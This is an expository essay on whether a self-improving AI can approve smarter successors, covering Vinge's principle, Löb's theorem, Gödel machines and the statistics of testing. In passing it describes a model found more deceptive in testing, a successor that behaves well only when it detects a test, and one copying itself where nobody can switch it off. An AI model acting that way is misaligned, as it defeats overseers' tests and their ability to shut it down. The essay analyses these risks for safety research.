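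OpenAI got a warning from the tests before the public used the model, and the tests cost far less than running it for millions of users. But OpenAI had already planned the release, so any forecasts it made during training had not ruled one out, and it had to finish training the model to find out that it shouldn't release it.

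## Must a designer foresee its successor's moves to improve itself?

OpenAI trained GPT-6.1 Astra without a reliable forecast of how honest it would be. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) argues that nobody can ever completely forecast a system smarter than they are.

A superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict all its decisions. Anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence.

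The subtitle of the 2020 journal version limits the claim to "accurately predicting all actions". Yampolskiy accepts that a statistical forecast can do better than chance and that a designer may know what goal the system will pursue.

### A perfect forecast that comes too late

The proof has an unstated premise that the prediction arrives in time to act on. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes, a typical time for one tournament move. A person with the program's code, a pencil and paper could predict its move exactly by working through the same positions. At one position a minute, this would take about 68,000 years, so the prediction would come far too late to use in the game.

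Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* gives the same argument about chess, but limits it to predictions made "without machine aid". In a comment on the page, a reader raises the pencil-and-paper case and objects that the principle needs a time limit.

With the premise included, the argument shows only that nobody can predict every decision of a better decision-maker as quickly as it decides, which is true almost by definition. The argument doesn't rule out an exact forecast that takes 20 times as long, and a designer can take as long as it likes before switching the successor on. It also gives no estimate of the extra time, whereas the hierarchy theorems give one for some programs.

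Predicting a few of a person's decisions doesn't require being as smart as they are. Lloyd's wife could predict his lunch order without being able to write his papers. Some situations also leave only one sensible choice. In noughts and crosses, any competent player, including a superintelligence, will block a line that the opponent is about to complete. Arbital therefore restricts the principle to domains too complicated for perfect play.

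A designer who doesn't know what a program will do can sometimes still prove that it will never do a particular thing. For example, the designer can prove that a variable never exceeds 100 by tracking only its range, without working out its value at any step. So Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible doesn't follow.

### Expecting Deep Blue to win

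Yudkowsky (2016) points out in *Vingean reflection* that Deep Blue's programmers decided to run it against Kasparov without knowing what moves it would make. But they knew how it searched through possible continuations of the game, so they could conclude that it would try to win.

Someone who can't predict a player's moves can still predict the result of the game. In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster while a weak player tries to guess the moves. In any given position, the weak player would guess the same move for either of them, the one that looks best to a weak player. Believing that Kasparov is stronger changes only the weak player's forecast of who will win.

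Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you give each a probability of 5%. You would give the same probabilities for a player who chose by rolling a 20-sided die, but you would expect Deep Blue to beat the die roller easily. A move that looks bad to you probably is bad if the die roller made it, but if Deep Blue made it, you have probably missed something.

This kind of forecast is usually harder than it is in chess. Deep Blue's programmers wrote the goal of the game into its code, so they could be much surer that it would try to win than that it would succeed. It lost its first match against Kasparov 4–2 in 1996 and won the rematch by only 3½–2½. Nobody writes a goal into a language model's parameters, so its designers have to find out what it is trying to do.

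### Statements about whatever the successor does

Vinge's principle is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who had trouble writing about a character far more intelligent than himself. The principle implies that a self-improving program must approve a smarter successor without knowing exactly what the successor will do. Reasoning under this constraint is called Vingean reflection.

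The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) summarises a paper on the subject by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. They argue that expected utility theory, the usual model of rational choice, doesn't fit the problem.

In the simplest version of that theory, an agent plans backwards from the end, so it must settle what it would do in every later situation before it can choose its first step. If each of 40 steps can bring one of two observations, the plan must cover about 1.1 trillion possible histories. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, object that a designer who could check what its successor would do in all of these histories would already know all the successor's actions, so the successor wouldn't be any smarter.

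The alternative is to mention the successor's actions only inside general statements. A proof of this kind can be very short:

1. The successor takes an action only after a checker has accepted a proof that the action is safe.
2. If the checker accepts a proof that an action is safe, the action is safe.
3. Therefore, whatever the successor does will be safe.

The designer can confirm the first line by reading the checker and the part of the code that controls the successor's outputs. The designer doesn't need to know how the successor comes up with its actions, so approving a successor that thinks a thousand times as fast takes no longer.

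The second line is the difficult one. If the designer and the successor share axioms, Löb's theorem implies that a designer who could prove that line for every action could also prove every action safe, including disastrous ones.

Some proofs avoid the need to foresee a successor's moves. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* describes a toy game in which a program, X, loses if it ever turns down chocolate. X may also be offered a successor, Y, to replace it. X accepts Y only if the ordinary axioms of arithmetic prove that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X.

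X can't lose in one step, because it always says yes to chocolate. Any successor it accepts therefore can't lose in one step either, so X can't lose in two steps, even if it hands over to Y after the first. The same reasoning covers three steps, four steps and so on. X will accept an exact copy of itself, since a program can't lose sooner than itself. Whoever checks this argument must trust arithmetic, but X doesn't have to prove that arithmetic is trustworthy. The argument is easier to make because the game defines losing exactly, whereas nobody has a comparable definition of harming people.

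Other solutions have odd side effects. *Vingean Reflection*, a set of notes from a MIRI workshop, describes an agent that trusts its future versions to achieve its goal, so each version leaves the job to the next and none ever does it. The notes also describe an agent that finds a theorem in its own notebook. It knows that it must have proved the theorem, but it can't use it without proving it again.

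Löb's theorem doesn't create this obstacle for agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch conditions under which such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. One of their theorems assumes that the agent's separate decisions already fit together well. They find the result unsatisfying because the agent then trusts itself only because of an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable".

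### A machine that rewrites itself when it has a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that uses general proofs to improve itself. It starts with one part that interacts with the outside world, for example by controlling a robot, and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, its own initial code and whatever is known about its surroundings. They also define a utility function u, typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

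The proof searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that, at some time t,

> u(switch to the new program) > u(keep the present program).

If the machine finds such a proof, it switches to the new program, which may overwrite anything in the old software, including the proof searcher. Keeping the present program means continuing to search, so the right side already includes the value of any better program the search might find later. If the axioms are consistent, switching on the basis of such a proof is therefore better than waiting.

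The inequality doesn't include any of the new program's actions, and the machine only has to show which side is larger, without calculating either. Schmidhuber gives the example of a change that doubles the speed of one part of the proof searcher. Suppose this part takes 1,000 steps each time, the machine will use it at least a million times, and making the change takes 10,000 steps. If the new version always returns the same results, it saves at least 500 million steps, far more than the change takes. Switching is therefore better as long as spare time is useful, whatever the proof searcher goes on to find.

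The machine can also use experiments. It may read part of its own memory and treat the contents as a proved fact, so it can run a program and use the output in a proof. Schmidhuber remarks that running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output.

The hierarchy theorems don't prevent any of this, because the machine doesn't have to judge every program. If it can't prove that a change is good, it doesn't make the change. It therefore misses improvements that are unprovable and those whose proofs take more time or memory than it has.

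Even a fairly simple proof can take very long to find. The initial searcher tries out small programs that write proofs, and the share of time each one gets shrinks exponentially with its length. With ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets a share of 10⁻²⁰. If that program needs 1,000 steps to write the proof, the search takes on the order of 10²³ steps. A computer doing a billion billion steps a second would need more than a day. For a program of 30 instructions, it would need about 30 million years. (The search still counts as optimal in O notation, because this factor doesn't grow with the size of the problem.)

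The proofs also depend on axioms about the outside world. These are easy to write for a machine that only has to press a lever, but nobody knows how to write them for a robot that works among people.

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) presents a small interpreter (a program that runs other programs) that can change its own rules for running them. Each change must come with a proof that it only adds to what the interpreter could already do, and the proof checker Lean must accept that proof.

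One change let a number act as an instruction to multiply, so (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The system rejected another change that would have doubled every numerical result, because 1 + 2 would have become 6. Amin suggests that language models could propose changes together with their proofs, so designers would need to trust only the checker.

This protects whatever already worked, but it doesn't show that a change is useful. It would also be hard to apply to a new language model, because companies train new models to give different answers than the old ones did.

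### Improving by trial and error

Evolution produced human intelligence without forecasting anything. Organisms vary, and the variants that reproduce more become more common. Most of the harm from this trial and error falls on the variants that die. Machine learning doesn't need a forecast of the finished model either. A training program measures a model's errors on some examples, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce them, and repeats this many times.

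AI research in 2026 still depended heavily on experiments. Scaling laws can let a company skip some large training runs, but they took Lourie and colleagues hundreds of small ones. OpenAI learned of GPT-6.1 Astra's faults by testing the finished model.

Some improvements come with a proof of correctness. For example, OpenAI's method for multiplying matrices, released in October 2026, is proven to give the right product for all matrices, so a designer who adopts it has to test only whether it is faster at the sizes the designer needs.

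The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defends ordinary testing in Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*. He argues, among other things, that self-improvement takes fewer changes than people imagine. Ten improvements of 30% each make a system more than 13 times as efficient, so a designer may need to get tens of changes right, but not billions.

The risk depends heavily on the number of changes. If each change had an independent 1% chance of introducing a serious fault that the tests missed, ten changes would carry about a 10% risk of at least one such fault, and a thousand would make one almost certain. Christiano expects faults in related changes to be highly correlated, which would make the total risk lower.

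He worries most about hidden faults, where the program behaves almost exactly as intended but has begun to pursue something else. He thinks designers can avoid these more easily than bugs in general, and that older versions of a system can monitor new ones. The report that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive gives this view some support, since tests detected the problem, though nobody knows how many deceptions tests have missed.

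Soares and Fallenstein think extensive testing isn't enough for systems at or above the human level unless designers also understand why the system should keep working outside the test conditions. They cite a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm turned a circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. Such a circuit can pass every test in the laboratory and then fail when moved to another room.

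### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a successor fails in a fraction p of its uses, and that trials are independent and typical of later use. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p = 0.3% and n = 1,000. So if a designer sees no failures in 1,000 trials, either the failure rate is below about 0.3% or an event with at most a 5% chance has occurred. Statisticians call this an upper bound of 0.3% with 95% confidence. In general the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

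The table compares the number of trials with a million later uses.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without failure | Share of a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 0.03% |
| 0.3% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 30% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 300% |

If a successor will be used a million times, a designer who can tolerate a failure rate of 0.3% needs very few test trials compared with the number of uses. But that rate would mean about 3,000 failures. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes three million trials, three times the number of uses. Even at that rate, the chance of at least one failure in the million uses is 63%.

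A designer may care more about the chance of no failures. If every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start, then after n trials without failure, the chance that the next m uses also go well is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 1,000 such trials, the chance of a million uses without failure is 0.1%. After a million, it is 50%. A designer can be more confident if something other than the trials gives good reason to expect a low failure rate.

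Each new version needs its own trials, because the old version's results came from a different program. Testing ten successive versions to the level of one in a million would take 30 million trials.

Knowledge of the design can greatly reduce these numbers. Suppose the designer can prove that the successor fails only on messages about payments, which make up one use in 1,000. An overall failure rate of one in a million would then mean one failure in 1,000 payment messages, and ruling that out takes 3,000 trials on such messages instead of 3 million on all messages. Extrapolating from the probability of rare behaviour on each query can also save trials, though the errors are sometimes large.

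All these figures assume that the trials are typical of real use. If a successor can distinguish a test from real use and has a reason to behave well in tests, it could pass 3 million trials and fail on its first day of real use. Some faults also take a long time to appear. If one appears only after a year of running, every trial has to last a year to detect it. Running the trials in parallel shortens the wait to one year but doesn't reduce the computation.

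### When do these limits slow self-improvement?

Even if a designer has to run each successor to find out how good it is, self-improvement doesn't have to be slow when runs take little time and compute and mistakes are easy to undo. Developers of the chess program Stockfish have each changed version play thousands of games against the old one and keep the change only if the results are better, so they don't have to foresee its moves. Leaving out draws, it takes about 10,000 games to distinguish a win rate of 51% from one of 50%. A bad version loses some games but does no other harm.

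Halving the size of an improvement quadruples the number of games needed to detect it, so it makes sense to collect small changes and test them together. Christiano estimates that waiting until the changes add up to 30% would slow progress by less than a quarter.

Sometimes a user can check every answer instead of testing a sample. If a successor factors large numbers, the user can multiply the factors together and catch any mistake before it does harm. The user then doesn't need to forecast how often the successor is wrong. But many of the tasks that people want a successor for, such as running a company, have results that are harder to check.

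The limits are much more serious when a single run can do lasting harm. With a failure rate of 0.3%, the expected loss is 3 cents per use if a failure costs $10, but $30,000 per use if it costs $10 million. Some harms can't be undone. If the successor might copy itself to computers where nobody can switch it off, the designer can't measure the rate of that failure in real use, because there may be no chance to recover from the first one.

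Testing a successor on an isolated computer avoids the harm it could do in real use, but such tests are less typical of that use, and a capable successor may notice the difference. The designer can also look for a proof that the successor is safe, or give it very little power at first and increase it gradually. Both take time, and a proof may not exist.

But this delay affects only designers who insist on good evidence. No theorem prevents someone from switching on an untested successor, and it may well be an improvement. Christiano describes the concern that careful designers could fall behind competitors who let their systems' values change, although he expects AI systems with human-level reasoning to be able to do much of the checking themselves. A program that improves itself faces the same trade-off between speed and care. If it has a goal, it has a reason to be careful, since a successor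 with a different goal might work against it.
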